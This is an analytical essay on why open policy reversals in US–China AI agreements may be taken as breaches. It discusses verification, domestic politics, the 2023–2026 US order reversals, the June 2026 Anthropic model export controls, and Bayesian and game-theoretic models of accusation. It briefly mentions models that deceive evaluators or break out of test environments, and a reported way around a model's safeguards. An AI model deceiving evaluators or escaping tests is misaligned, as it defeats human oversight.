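# How a change of policy comes to be treated as a breach in AI agreements between rival states

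## What AI agreements promise, and how a change of policy differs from a breach

Rival states may make each other promises about artificial intelligence (AI), such as how large a system their companies may train or when one government must warn the other of an accident. These promises can be binding treaties or political commitments, which have no legal force. Most summit statements are political commitments. Keeping either kind of promise usually requires domestic rules and institutions, such as a rule that obliges companies to hand over data and an agency with the staff to read it. The next government can change the rule or close the agency. A policy reversal is an open change of this kind that alters what the state does under an agreement. The other state may notice only that something it had come to expect has stopped, and it may take this for cheating.

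### What states might promise

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues sort possible agreements into five types. States can agree to transfer knowledge, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources, prepare for emergencies, or regulate AI by shared rules. The last two types are much harder to check today than the first three, and they include most proposals for the United States and China.

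The most ambitious proposals limit compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. States can count it in operations or chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training. Compute suits an agreement because chips are physical objects, and Harack and colleagues judge it easier to control than data or algorithms. They think that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them now, but expect verification to become possible after about five years of serious effort.

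Exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release is a smaller promise, because it doesn't oblige anyone to test anything. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in talks with China, said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to make such an exchange, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would come closer to a duty.

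States might also promise to alert each other to incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers. Much of what this promise would require depends on definitions that nobody has published. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on the agenda for the talks, 玉渊谭天 asks which incidents a state must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if it doesn't.

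Leaders have found human control of weapons the easiest promise to make. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. In November 2026 Bessent reported that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

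As of December 2026, the United States and China have an AI dialogue and an agreed channel for incident alerts, but they have published no verification terms. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the dialogue to exchanging technical knowledge and would not seek even shared norms. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, as wanting agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. How much the two states promise affects later accusations of cheating, because a state that has agreed only to talk has few commitments it could be accused of breaking.

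### States A and B

An invented case shows the difficulty more clearly than the real ones. Two rival states, A and B, agree to send each other a quarterly report on large training runs, defined as those using more than 10^26 operations. The agreement lets each state choose how to collect the figures. State A collects them under an executive order, which a president can issue without a vote in the legislature and the next president can revoke. Companies in A file their figures with a ministry, which compiles the report and sends it to B.

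B receives reports for six quarters. Then A elects a new government, which revokes the order and says the paperwork burdened A's companies. The companies stop filing, so B receives no report at the end of the quarter and must decide whether to treat this as a change of policy or a breach.

A's duty to report is a policy-dependent term because whether A performs it depends on a domestic rule that A can change alone. The missing report is an interruption, a visible stop in data that a partner had come to expect.

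### The three steps of verification

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process states can use to assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Splitting that process into three steps is useful because A and B could disagree at any of them.

B begins by collecting evidence. It can gather some without A's help, from satellite images or through spies, but it needs A's cooperation for the rest. Harack and colleagues call A the Prover, which tries to show that it is complying, and B the Verifier, which examines what it can and draws inferences. The quarterly reports require A's cooperation, and they are weak evidence even when they arrive, because A writes them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight. A dispute at this step is about access. B may ask for the logs behind a figure, and A may refuse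 because the logs would expose military or commercial secrets.

Next B has to work out from the evidence what happened. Satellite images might show that a data centre in A drew enormous amounts of power for three months. That could be one very large training run, several smaller runs, or a company serving a popular model to its customers. A and B can look at the same images and disagree about which of these took place.

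The last step is the compliance judgement, which decides whether the facts amount to a breach. Suppose both states accept that a company in A trained a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and, some weeks later, trained the same model further with another 5 × 10^25. Each part is under the threshold, but the total, 1.2 × 10^26, is over it. Whether A had to report depends on what the agreement means by a "run", which B cannot determine by taking more measurements.

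Technical research helps more with the earlier steps than with the last. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, lists among its limitations that its analysis ends when a violation is detected and leaves open what response should follow. It also does not cover how the United States and China would check that the other's domestic enforcement works, and it notes that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions may become obstacles before technical limits do.

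The public already knows that A revoked the order and that B got no report, so the immediate dispute between A and B is about how to judge those facts. But B will also want to know whether companies in A are training very large models without reporting it. To find out, B must go back to collecting evidence, and it now has less than it had before.

Experts from both countries now work on these questions together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, has twelve authors, including Chinese and American scholars. It explores the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries on verification, drawing on lessons from past cooperation, and asks how to turn a broad goal of AI governance into a concrete claim that somebody can check. It then discusses three complementary approaches, which it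 calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. The paper is meant to support dialogue, and it says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing, with public authorities and industry involved.

A joint paper by scholars commits neither government, but it is not an isolated effort. Researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, an expert at Tsinghua University, argues for tamper-evident records and for cryptography that can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.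 IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

### Five explanations for one missing report

B's empty inbox is compatible with at least five different stories about A.

| Explanation | What has happened in A | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Open policy reversal | The government revoked the order, and reporting stopped with it | A published decree that predates the missed report; A's own officials no longer receive the figures |
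| Inability to perform | A still means to report, but the ministry lacks the staff, money or data | Budget and staffing records; late or partial reports; a request for more time or for help |
| Disagreement about meaning | A believes that it had nothing to report under the terms as it reads them | A reading that A stated before the quarter in question and applies equally to B's reports |
| Lawful exit | A has used a right to leave the agreement or to stop performing | A formal notice that meets the agreement's conditions, and a notice period that has run out |
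| Hidden violation | Companies or agencies in A carry out large runs, and A conceals them | Power use, chip purchases or insiders' testimony that contradict A's account; filings that continue in secret |

A breach is conduct that an agreement forbids, or a failure to do what it requires, whether or not the agreement is legally binding. A policy reversal can therefore be a breach. If the agreement is still in force, A has breached it by not sending B the report it owed, even if A revoked the order openly. The reversal is a change in A's domestic policy, but whether A committed a breach depends on whether its conduct matched its promise. People who call a state a cheat usually mean that it concealed what it was doing, which a state that reverses its policy openly has not done. A lawful exit differs from a breach because A owes nothing under the agreement once the exit takes effect.

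Outside observers can easily underrate a state's inability to carry out an agreement. The alert channel between the United States and China is a real example. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that no federal law or regulation requires American AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and that the main federal body for testing AI has a yearly budget of only $15 million. In China, according to the same article, several agencies share the oversight of AI, some of them lack the technical skill, and many of the best experts work in institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. If a serious incident occurred and no alert came, the government that should have sent it might not have known about the incident.

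Small differences in wording can lead to disagreements about meaning. After the summit of September 2026, the American text put the next AI exchange "by November" and the Chinese text put it "in November", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The differences can also be larger. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compared the two governments' readouts (their own published accounts) of the May 2026 summit and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it.

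An open reversal and a hidden violation are the hardest pair to tell apart, because the reversal can conceal the violation. A might revoke the order for the reason it gives or to hide a training run it has already planned, and the wording of the decree would be the same. Timing helps a little, since a decree that fulfils an old campaign pledge is less suspicious than one issued a week after B asked about a particular data centre. Better evidence would be whether A's security agencies still collect the figures for their own use. If they do, A has the data and has chosen to withhold it. But B would struggle to find this out, because the evidence is held inside A's government.

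An honest A would also have trouble clearing itself, because it would need to show that no large run took place. Harack and colleagues count the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. One undeclared run would be enough to settle the matter against A, but however many idle data centres A shows B, there could be another that B has not seen.

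### Two opposed worries

Partners may punish honest policy changes as cheating. If B calls the missing report a violation, it will probably stop sending its own. A, which believes it hid nothing, will take the charge as a sign of bad faith, and both states will lose information about each other's training runs because of a domestic dispute over paperwork. Governments that foresee this may promise less. The "parallel" model that MacCarthy and Schonander favour, in which each side takes precautions for its own reasons and tells the other about them, avoids most of the problem but gives neither side much assurance. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

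The opposite worry is that states will excuse cheating as a change of policy. If B accepts "we changed our policy" as a sufficient answer, A can revoke the order, train whatever it likes for two quarters and then restore the order with its reputation intact. In the American debate, this worry is mainly about China. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicts that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith" on AI safety. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports critics' charge that Beijing has a long history of dissembling, including on arms control, and concedes that they may be right. These are judgements about one government's intentions, and McGuire's is part of an argument for maximum pressure through export controls. The worry applies to other states too, because any state that gains from a secret training run has a reason to want an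 excuse that its partner cannot test. Frequent elections regularly provide plausible excuses of this kind.

People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether B should accuse A, because they weigh the two possible mistakes differently. Let p be the probability, in B's view, that the silence hides a large run. Let F be the harm to B of treating an honest partner as a cheat, and M the harm of treating a cheat as honest. Accusing A has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and accepting its explanation has an expected harm of pM, so B does better to accuse when p is greater than F / (F + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is one half. If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold is one tenth, and B should accuse even though nearly nine in ten such silences may be innocent. Someone who fears a catastrophe from an undeclared training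 run will set M very high, while someone who thinks the agreement itself prevents catastrophes will set F high as well.

The calculation leaves out that B can ask A what happened before deciding whether it was a breach or a change of policy. Asking is easy, but it helps only if a cheating A would have to answer differently from an honest one, and either could say that the policy has changed.

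## How international promises come to depend on domestic politics

State A stopped sending its reports because a new president revoked an order, but promises between governments can fail at home in several other ways. Political scientists often study these failures using Robert Putnam's (1988) description of diplomacy as a game that leaders play at two tables. Foreign governments sit at one table, and legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the other. A move that makes sense at one table may be unwise at the other.

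Putnam calls approval at the domestic table ratification, and he uses the word broadly. It covers the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate and any other domestic decision that an agreement needs before it can work, such as labour unions' cooperation with an austerity programme. A government's win-set is the set of agreements that would win approval at home. Suppose countries A and B are negotiating how large a training run must be before they report it to each other. A's politicians want less paperwork and will accept any threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations or more. B's politicians want more information and will accept any threshold up to 5 × 10^26. The win-sets overlap, and the negotiators settle on 10^26. Then an election in A brings in politicians who would accept nothing below 10^27. The agreement now lies outside A's win-set, and no threshold would satisfy both countries.

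Putnam was mainly concerned with getting an agreement approved in the first place. With a policy-dependent term, the difficulty of getting approval lasts as long as the agreement does, because someone in A has to keep approving the reports every quarter.

Putnam also distinguishes two ways of failing to deliver. In voluntary defection, a government could keep its promise but decides not to. In involuntary defection, a leader cannot deliver because people at home refuse. For example, American negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing imports for customs, but Congress would not ratify the change. Partners may have trouble telling the two kinds apart, and Putnam warns that a calculating negotiator might present voluntary defection as involuntary. Leaders also have a reason to plead weakness at home during the bargaining,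 whether or not the plea is true, because a leader who seems unable to concede more may get better terms.

A president who revokes a predecessor's order fits neither type well, because the predecessor can no longer keep the promise and the new president never made it. The failure looks voluntary if B thinks of A as a single actor, but more like Congress's refusal over the American Selling Price if B thinks of A as a series of governments.

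Partners are not always so suspicious. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Carter promised to end controls on American oil prices. The agreement had no staged timetable to protect against cheating, and the Germans and Japanese acted more than six months before Carter did. The negotiators worried instead about whether Carter could get his part past opponents at home, and his team worked hard to convince them that he could. But these governments were allies. Rivals who doubt a partner's ability to deliver will usually doubt its honesty too.

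### From a domestic event to a missed delivery

How quickly a government can reverse a policy depends mainly on how many people have to agree. A president acting alone by executive order can do it in a day. Political commitments are the most exposed to sudden reversal because they often rest only on current policy, but a treaty term is also exposed if the government carries it out by executive order. A real counterpart to State A's order is President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about very large computing clusters. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

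Officials can also change what a promise covers by redefining a term in it. The 10^26 figure in the 2023 order was a starting point, and the Secretary of Commerce had to set the technical conditions and update them regularly. If the United States had promised another country a report on every run above "the reporting threshold", the Secretary could have made the promise ineffective by raising the number while the order stayed in force. Such a change can take from days to months. It affects promises that use terms defined in domestic rules, and a partner may overlook it because the reports keep arriving but list fewer runs.

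Promises to exchange test results or answer an alert depend on a staffed office, which a government can rename or close within weeks. In June 2025 the Commerce Department changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also gave national security and American competitiveness more weight in the mandate of the institute, the federal body that tests advanced models. A partner that had agreed to work with the institute could still have contacted the office, but might reasonably have asked whether the staff considered themselves bound by the agreement. The answer would depend partly on whether the agreement named the office or the task.

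Legislatures control money, which they usually grant a year at a time. Refusing to fund a promise hurts it if it needs staff, equipment or construction, but the effect is slow, as it was in the budget fights over plutonium disposal under an agreement between the United States and Russia. A government can also miss an obligation without anyone deciding to abandon it. The US government shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025 because Congress had not agreed on spending, and a quarterly report due in those weeks could have been missed even if every member of Congress supported it.

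A law that conflicts with an agreement takes months or years to pass, so partners can generally see it coming. Inside the United States, such a law can override even a ratified treaty, and the next president cannot simply revoke it. State laws matter too, because Washington might collect its figures from reports that companies file under them. Federal action against those laws could then cut off the figures. In December 2025, Trump signed an order to curb the states' power to regulate AI, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

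Courts are harder to predict. A case may run for years and then end in a judgment that takes effect immediately. That judgment can affect any promise that needs domestic legal force, including a treaty. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey an international court's ruling on the rights of Mexican prisoners, even though President George W. Bush had directed state courts to comply. Texas then executed one of the prisoners, which put the United States in breach of an international obligation that Bush had tried to keep.

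### Reversals in American AI policy

Since 2023 the US government has repeatedly changed what it requires of AI developers and who may use their models. Each change would have altered what the government could offer a foreign partner.

| Date | What the US government did | What it could then have offered a partner |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Required developers to report large training runs | Figures that companies had a legal duty to supply |
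| 20 January 2025 | Revoked the requirement | Whatever companies chose to volunteer |
| June 2025 | Renamed the AI Safety Institute and changed its mandate | Results of voluntary tests, from a body with different priorities |
| 2 June 2026 | Invited developers to share new models 30 days before release | Early knowledge of some models |
| 12 June 2026 | Required a licence before foreigners could use two Anthropic models | No access to them without a licence |
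| 26 June 2026 | Exempted selected US organisations for one of the models | Still no general foreign access |
| 30 June 2026 | Withdrew the controls | Access again, if the company agreed |

In January 2025 Trump openly revoked the AI order, together with dozens of others, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A foreign government would have struggled to learn why from that document, because its opening section attacks diversity programmes and border policy and gives no reason specific to AI. Trump issued a separate order on AI three days later.

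Anyone abroad could find out what had ended and when, because both presidents reported to Congress. Biden had used emergency powers for the part of his order that called for records and reports on foreigners who use American cloud services, including to train large AI models. He informed Congress of this in the White House's *House Document 118-75*. Trump reported the revocation to Congress on 17 March 2025, in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

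In 2026 the administration moved back towards oversight. On 21 May Trump pulled a draft order, reportedly because he feared that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The draft had asked developers to share their models for up to 90 days before release, and the signed version cut this to 30, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some of the new order's tasks similar to those in the earlier order that Trump had revoked. Developers could decline to take part, though, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the text explicitly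 prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements.

Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the AI company Anthropic, forbidding it to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models without a licence. Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed officials, and Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

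The letter also changed the practical meaning of "export". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export-control bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. The opinions were still on the bureau's website and nobody had amended the regulations, but under the letter, remote use of a model counted as an export. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and had not needed to.

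Congress and the courts could only react. Rep. Liccardo's office sent Lutnick questions six days after the directive (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. DW reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

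The licence demand rested on an export-control statute from 2018, so a lawyer could argue that it did not contradict the order of 2 June. That argument would have done little to reassure a foreign government that had relied on the order. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a government regulating powerful AI in a way it had previously indicated it wouldn't.

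The European Union faced an early version of this problem. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access days later. The offer came from a company, so no government had broken a promise to Europe. If Washington had made the offer as a political commitment, European officials would have had to decide whether to protest. Any who protested at once would have been objecting to a policy that ended less than three weeks later.

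Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The new majorities can withhold money and summon officials to hearings, but to overturn an executive order by law they need either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Bills that the old Congress does not pass will lapse. The bills pending in June 2026 included the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the export-control bureau explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. A partner would gain most from rules in a statute, even strict ones, because a president could not withdraw them by letter.

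### Reversals in China

China's policy on AI models has shifted as well, but outsiders have had much less to read about it. Chinese companies have typically published their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. According to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), China was moving by July 2026 towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, with access limited to approved users. The shift was partial at most, since Chinese companies were still publishing the weights of strong models in November.

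MacCarthy also reports that Chinese authorities had told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would let the United States monitor users. American AI companies do not officially serve China, but many Chinese researchers reached the models through foreign proxies, and the authorities had quietly tolerated this.

His account of the two changes contains no decree, date or named agency, perhaps only because the commentary is short. But the proxies show why a Chinese reversal can be hard to document. A government that has merely tolerated a practice has no published rule to repeal. When it stops tolerating the practice, foreigners learn of the change from users who have lost access, and they may not be able to tell whether Beijing or a cautious local official made the decision.

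Closing a model's weights would matter to an AI agreement even if no clause mentioned them. A foreign laboratory can download an open model and test it for dangerous abilities without permission, but it needs permission once the developer closes the model. China might have an honest reason for closing a model, since MacCarthy describes Chinese leaders as afraid that the United States could use Chinese models to attack China's networks. China might also want to hide what a new model can do.

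Chinese rules vary in how firmly they would support a promise. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained the differences to The Indian Express in September 2026. A national standards committee released the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments among the risks, and asks developers to check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and it gives no outside evaluator an enforceable right to continuing access during training. The binding rules do cover training data and algorithms, but only for companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Publishing weights may not clearly count as offering such a service. A promise based on the framework could therefore change with its next edition, and one based on the binding rules might never have covered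 a model that a company keeps for its own use.

### Do elections make states unreliable?

On balance, the evidence does not suggest that countries with frequent elections are less reliable in keeping international promises. Most of that evidence comes from military alliances.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. They tested whether states ended alliances before the scheduled date when a new leader drew support from different domestic interests than the previous leader had. Such changes were associated with early endings in nondemocracies but had no effect on the probability of early endings in democracies.

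The study concludes that democratic institutions moderate the effect of a new supporting coalition on a state's alliances. That should reassure America's AI partners less than it seems to, because alliances usually rest on formal treaties, often approved by a legislature, whereas the American AI rules of 2023 to 2026 came largely from orders and letters. Legislatures and courts may be what keeps a democracy's alliances steady, and a president acting alone can change policy before either has had a say.

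Earlier studies of whether democracies make reliable allies reached conflicting answers, partly because they measured different things. Kurt Gaubatz found in 1996 that alliances between democracies last longer than other alliances. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that shifting majorities make democracies less reliable allies, and found them less likely to come to an ally's aid in war. Both results could be right, since an alliance can remain in force for decades and still fail when war comes. The second measure is closer to what B cares about in an AI agreement, because an agreement that remains in force without the reports is of little use to B.

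Leaders and elections only partly explain why states abandon their commitments. Leeds and Savun found in *Terminating Alliances* (2007) that states were more likely to abandon alliances opportunistically after a change in international power, in a member's political institutions or in its outside alliances. Democracies were less likely to do so, as were states whose alliances were linked to other issues. Patrick Mello's *Paths towards coalition defection* (2020) covers 51 leaders from 29 democracies in the Iraq War coalition, an informal arrangement closer to a political commitment than to a treaty. Mello found that most of these cases did not fit the pattern described in earlier studies, in which governments pull out because of coming elections or new leaders.

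*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits from international organisations since 1914, about 80 per cent of them withdrawals and the rest forced suspensions. Governments tend to withdraw when their preferences have drifted away from those of other members or when their power is declining, and many withdraw to bargain for changes. Domestic politics can drive a particular exit, but the study finds no systematic link between exits and nationalism or populism.

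Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that about 90 per cent of threats to withdraw from international organisations were not carried out, and that about half of the states that left one later returned. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, under President Reagan and returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, and is due to leave once more on 31 December 2026. These figures support patience when a partner's new government announces that it wants to leave, although von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that leaving damages a state's reputation for reliability. They studied formal organisations with at least three members, most of which make a departing state wait six months to a year. A training run can finish in less time than that, so patience would harm B more than it harms the members of UNESCO.

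### What carries over to one-party states

Putnam's account also covers states that are not democracies. He notes that Japan's unelected military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty in 1930. In China, ministries, Party bodies and local governments can all keep a national promise from being carried out. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Local officials would have similar reasons to protect a large AI laboratory that brought their city growth and prestige. China's central government could then unknowingly send a false report.

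The findings of Leeds and colleagues on military alliances suggest that a one-party state may look steady while one coalition holds power and become less predictable when another takes over. They are only weak evidence about AI agreements, and because Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, no succession has yet tested its recent AI policies. A study that counts changes of leader would also miss policy changes made under the same leader, such as China's move towards closed models and the American reversals of June 2026, when one administration imposed its controls, loosened them and withdrew them within eighteen days.

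## Why the two sides are not equally exposed to accusation

A partner can accuse a state of breaking a promise only if it notices that something has changed, and changes in the United States are much easier to notice than changes in China. But exposure to accusation also depends on other factors, and the same state may not be worse off in all of them. Inspections may reveal more of one state's secrets than the other's, and one state may be better able to convince third countries that its accusations are true.

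### What each side can see

American governments change policy largely in public. Presidents publish their orders, companies challenge them in court, members of Congress release their letters to agencies, and officials talk to reporters. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Bloomberg article that made the Commerce Secretary's letter to Anthropic public on 16 June 2026, four days after he sent it. Officials in Beijing could read the letter as soon as most people in Washington could.

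China publishes its laws and decrees, and its internet regulator lists registered generative AI services. State media announce new policies, and publicly traded companies file accounts. But ministries can also change what companies do through private instructions, which foreigners rarely learn about through lawsuits or leaks.

Foreigners also overlook some of what China does publish. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, cites the China scholar David Shambaugh, who finds the Chinese military "actually quite transparent about a wide range of subjects" in Chinese-language publications that American scholars rarely use. Gallagher reports that Chinese observers of the United States often have a different complaint, that they cannot work out how the American political system arrives at particular policies. Even if they read every executive order,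 they may be unable to tell which ones the next president will keep.

Both countries have satellites and spies, but these help less with AI than they did with missiles. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state cannot reliably learn in detail what another state is computing without that state's cooperation. Both governments therefore have to rely heavily on reports and public records, which are much fuller on the American side.

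### What an interruption tells a partner

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how this difference affects accusations. Suppose that before B looks at the evidence for a given quarter, it puts the chance of a violation by A at p. Let a be the chance that a violation shows up as an interruption, and q the chance that an honest A causes one anyway, perhaps through an election or a budget dispute. The chance that an interruption reflects a violation is then

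P(violation given interruption) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)q)

The table applies the rule to two kinds of state. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for the United States or China.

| | Open, changeable state | Closed, steady state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation before B looks (p) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance that a violation causes an interruption (a) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Chance that an honest state causes one (q) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
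| Chance of a violation after an interruption | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Chance of a violation after no interruption | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Innocent interruptions per 100 quarters | 36 | 4.5 |

Over a hundred quarters, the open state commits ten violations, eight of which cause interruptions. The ninety quarters in which it complies produce another 36. B therefore sees 44 interruptions, of which 18 per cent reflect violations. The closed state produces 7.5 interruptions, of which 40 per cent reflect violations. An interruption is therefore stronger evidence of a violation when it occurs in the closed state. But the open state has eight times as many interruptions without a violation, which give a suspicious partner many more occasions for a false charge.

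Whether B makes those charges depends on its threshold for accusing. If B considers a missed violation nine times as bad as a false accusation, its threshold is 0.1. It will then accuse both states after every interruption, making 36 false charges against the open state and four or five against the closed one. If B considers a missed violation only three times as bad, its threshold rises to 0.25. It will then accuse the closed state after every interruption but never the open one, even though eight of the open state's interruptions reflect real violations. A government that changes policy often could therefore hide a violation among its honest reversals.

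A quarter without an interruption reassures B less if the state is closed. The chance of a violation falls from 0.10 to 0.04 for the open state but only to 0.08 for the closed one, because seven in ten of the closed state's violations leave no visible trace. Iraq had this problem before the 2003 war. According to Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had been so good at hiding its programmes that analysts did not expect to find direct evidence, but it had suspended them by 1996. The analysts were right to give little weight to finding nothing, but it could not support the charge and should have lowered their suspicion slightly.

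The calculation starts with the same p for both states, which real governments would not do. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a state makes observers less confident in their earlier judgement of it. They may now want a written agreement with light reporting from a partner they had trusted. A rival that had seemed almost certain to cheat may become worth the risk if it accepts strong monitoring. Vaynman gives the example of 1987, when President Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles at home. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that December. Being changeable can therefore help a state get an agreement, even if it later leads to false accusations.

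B would also know more than the fact of an interruption. If the United States stopped sending reports, B could look up the order that ended them, its date and the objections to it. A warning beforehand would make an honest change even easier to recognise. B would have less to look up if China stopped sending reports. A cheat in either country might avoid an interruption altogether by sending false figures on time, which would make the value of *a* much lower than the one in the table.

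### Punishing a partner that may be honest

B deals with A every quarter, so it can threaten to stop cooperating if A cheats. Harack and colleagues use the theory of repeated games to explain why such a threat can work. Rivals can keep cooperating if each expects the other to detect a violation and punish it in later rounds, and quick detection makes this easier. The reasoning is simple if B can see what A did, and in 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter worked out what happens if B can't.

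Green and Porter modeled a cartel whose members have agreed to produce less to keep prices high. Each company sees the market price but not the others' output, so it can't tell whether a low price comes from a member secretly producing too much or from customers buying less. If the price falls below a certain level, all the companies raise production for a fixed time before they cooperate again. This threat deters every member from cheating, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The companies must go through with these even though each can work out that the others were honest, because cheating would become profitable if they stopped punishing low prices.

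*Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), by George Downs and David Rocke, applies the theory of repeated games to arms races and assumes that monitoring can miss violations. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), which they wrote with Siverson, lists four sources of uncertainty between rivals: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Any of these could explain a missing AI report, including problems of control if A failed to make its own companies and agencies comply.

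Under a strict trigger, B punishes every interruption, including those that occur when A is honest. Suppose A gains g from cheating for one quarter and loses L each time B punishes it. A is punished with probability a if it cheats and q if it is honest, so B deters cheating only if (a − q)L is at least g. With the illustrative numbers, L must be at least 2.5g for the open state and 4g for the closed one. At those minimums, an honest open state loses an average of g per quarter, as much as it could have gained by cheating, while an honest closed state loses only 0.2g. If B instead abandons the agreement for good at the first interruption, and each quarter is independent of the last, the agreement has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a year with an honest open state and an 81 per cent chance with an honest closed one.

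B could instead punish only two interruptions in a row. An honest open state would then have a 16 per cent chance of being punished over any two quarters. But a forbidden training run might need only one quarter, and cheating in just one of the two would add little risk, especially for a closed state, whose chance of punishment would rise from 0.25 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

A rule that the open state can tolerate is therefore almost useless against the closed one. B could apply a different rule to each partner, but a government held to the stricter rule would call this a double standard.

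### What inspection costs the inspected state

More information would help B avoid both mistakes, but B usually needs A's permission to get it. Coe and Vaynman explain why even an honest state might refuse. In their model, one state can secretly arm while another monitors it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must detect cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much about the monitored state's other forces and weaknesses that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own arms.

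The first requirement is easiest to write down for an agreement without inspectors:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

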